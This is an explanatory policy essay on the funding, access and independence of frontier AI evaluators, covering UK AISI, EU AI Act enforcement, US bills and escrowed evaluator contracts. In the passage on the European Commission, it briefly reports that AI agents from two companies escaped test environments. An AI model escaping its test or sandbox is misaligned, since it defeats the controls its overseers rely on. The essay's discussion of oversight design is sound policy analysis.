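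### Evaluation by the state

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most developed government evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than METR was at the time. AISI lists several occasions for testing a model, such as when it surpasses the previous best during training, or when its developer gives it new tools after release. AISI also helps fund METR, so British taxpayers already support an evaluator inside OpenAI.

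AISI doesn't need a company's money, but it has relied on voluntary agreements for access. OpenAI (2026) says it was among the first companies to sign one. A company that disliked AISI's findings could presumably decline to cooperate on its next model, so AISI has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

The European Commission has firmer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. These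 experts don't depend on the company for their appointment or their access, while each of OpenAI's four evaluators depends on OpenAI for at least one of the two.

The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission's powers may be weakest over models in training or internal use, which embedded evaluators are supposed to examine.

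The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The requirement guarantees evaluators some demand for their work, but it doesn't make the Commission their client.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft, and seems to be the proposal that Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they could not begin before mid-2028. Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act,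 would also set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. None of the three was law as of 4 December.

Other American industries have long had resident inspectors. As Charnock and colleagues describe, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps a permanent presence at the largest banks. Slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Nuclear plants and banks pay most of their regulators' costs through compulsory fees, so government evaluators at OpenAI wouldn't have to cost taxpayers much.

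Fees can still make a regulator timid if companies can choose between regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, fees from the savings bank Washington Mutual made up more than a tenth of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. The office treated the bank leniently until it failed, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI law could avoid this problem by giving developers only one evaluator to answer to.

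Politicians can also redirect a government evaluator. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission more focused on helping American companies compete. CAISI had far fewer resources than AISI in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, and three months later Transformer published *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A government may not welcome a report that delays AI it is buying for its army or companies it wants to win.

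Government officials with security clearances can test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, which most private evaluators can't do properly. But governments are major targets for spies, and a company may resist showing unreleased models to a foreign state. Governments also publish less. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports on government evaluations were rare, with AISI a partial exception, so a state evaluator might be independent of OpenAI but tell the public little.

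### Company payment under a stronger contract

OpenAI could reduce the influence of its payments to Apollo and Goodfire without waiting for a law. For example, it could sign a three-year, $3 million contract with an evaluator and pay $1 million at the start of each year to an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the money. The agent would release the money when the evaluator delivered a report that covered the agreed questions, whatever its findings. OpenAI could end the contract only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets, and an arbitrator would decide whether one had occurred.

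An evaluator that wrote a harsh report in the first year would then still be paid for two more years. In the third year, it would again have to consider its next contract, unless the two sides had ruled out renewal or left that decision to someone else. The table shows what each safeguard would do.

| Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, paid in advance | OpenAI delays payment over a draft | The evaluator has less reason to work hard |
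| Several years, with no dismissal over a finding | OpenAI replaces a critic early | Renewal at the end |
| Published contract | Secret terms favor OpenAI | Readers still can't see the evidence |
| Standard terms for every evaluator | OpenAI shops for an evaluator that accepts weak terms | OpenAI can still shop for a lenient one |
| Promise not to sue over agreed testing | The evaluator avoids legally risky tests | Disputes over what the two sides agreed |

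Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend the promise not to sue, known as a safe harbor, and also suggest having colleagues who work outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviews would cost little and would help counter the sympathy that grows between people who share an office.

These clauses protect Apollo's fee better than its ability to do the work. If OpenAI cut off Apollo's access in the second month, Apollo might keep its fee and have nothing to examine. The contract would have to protect access as firmly as payment, and Apollo would have to be willing to enforce it against a much richer company. A long contract could also lock OpenAI into a poor evaluator. Publishing the contract could help an attacker by revealing details of access, but OpenAI could redact those details and still disclose the fee, the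 contract's length and the grounds for dismissal.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, rather than its managers, could also choose and pay embedded evaluators. American law makes a listed company's audit committee, not its executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Under a similar arrangement at OpenAI, the managers whose work Apollo examines would no longer control Apollo's next contract, though the benefit would be limited because the Safety and Security Committee shares members with the company's board.

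Several laws and bills would build on company payment. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit of their compliance with the law. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let AI companies pay these evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

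The duty to report danger to the government would be an improvement on a private contract. But the payment rule, like OpenAI's promise, doesn't cover future contracts. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft as a whole is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

### What OpenAI, the evaluators and their critics prefer

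OpenAI wants the federal government to require outside assessments. It believes federal lawmakers are best placed to write consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports two California bills. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would set independence rules for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by September and were awaiting the governor's decision.

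In its June policy agenda, OpenAI also asked Congress to make CAISI evaluate the most capable models. This seems to conflict with its reported argument that the government lacks the expertise to lead oversight, but the two positions are compatible if the state sets the rules and tests some models itself while private evaluators do much of the detailed work. *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, in OpenAI's newsletter, suggests this arrangement by proposing that CAISI certify evaluators and coordinate their assessments. Neither Lehane's article nor the June agenda addresses who should pay the evaluators.

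Anthropic has been clearer about money but inconsistent. When it hired Accenture, it said pooled or government funds should pay for embedded evaluation, but its draft bill would let companies keep paying for it.

METR relies on donations, while Apollo prefers a market fee. Transluce says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". Some staff from all three co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for urgent work on alternatives to company payment but declines to recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

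OpenAI's critics have said less about payment than about access. Korbak, Von Arx and Mowshowitz all object mainly to how little the evaluators can see. Funding the work through a levy or a donation would not by itself have given Apollo more transcripts. Regardless of who paid, a law that guaranteed access would do more to address the critics' complaint.

A government-run levy would probably suit METR better than a voluntary fund that the companies managed. METR already accepts public money from AISI and the European AI Office, and the companies could threaten to stop paying into a voluntary fund after a report they disliked.
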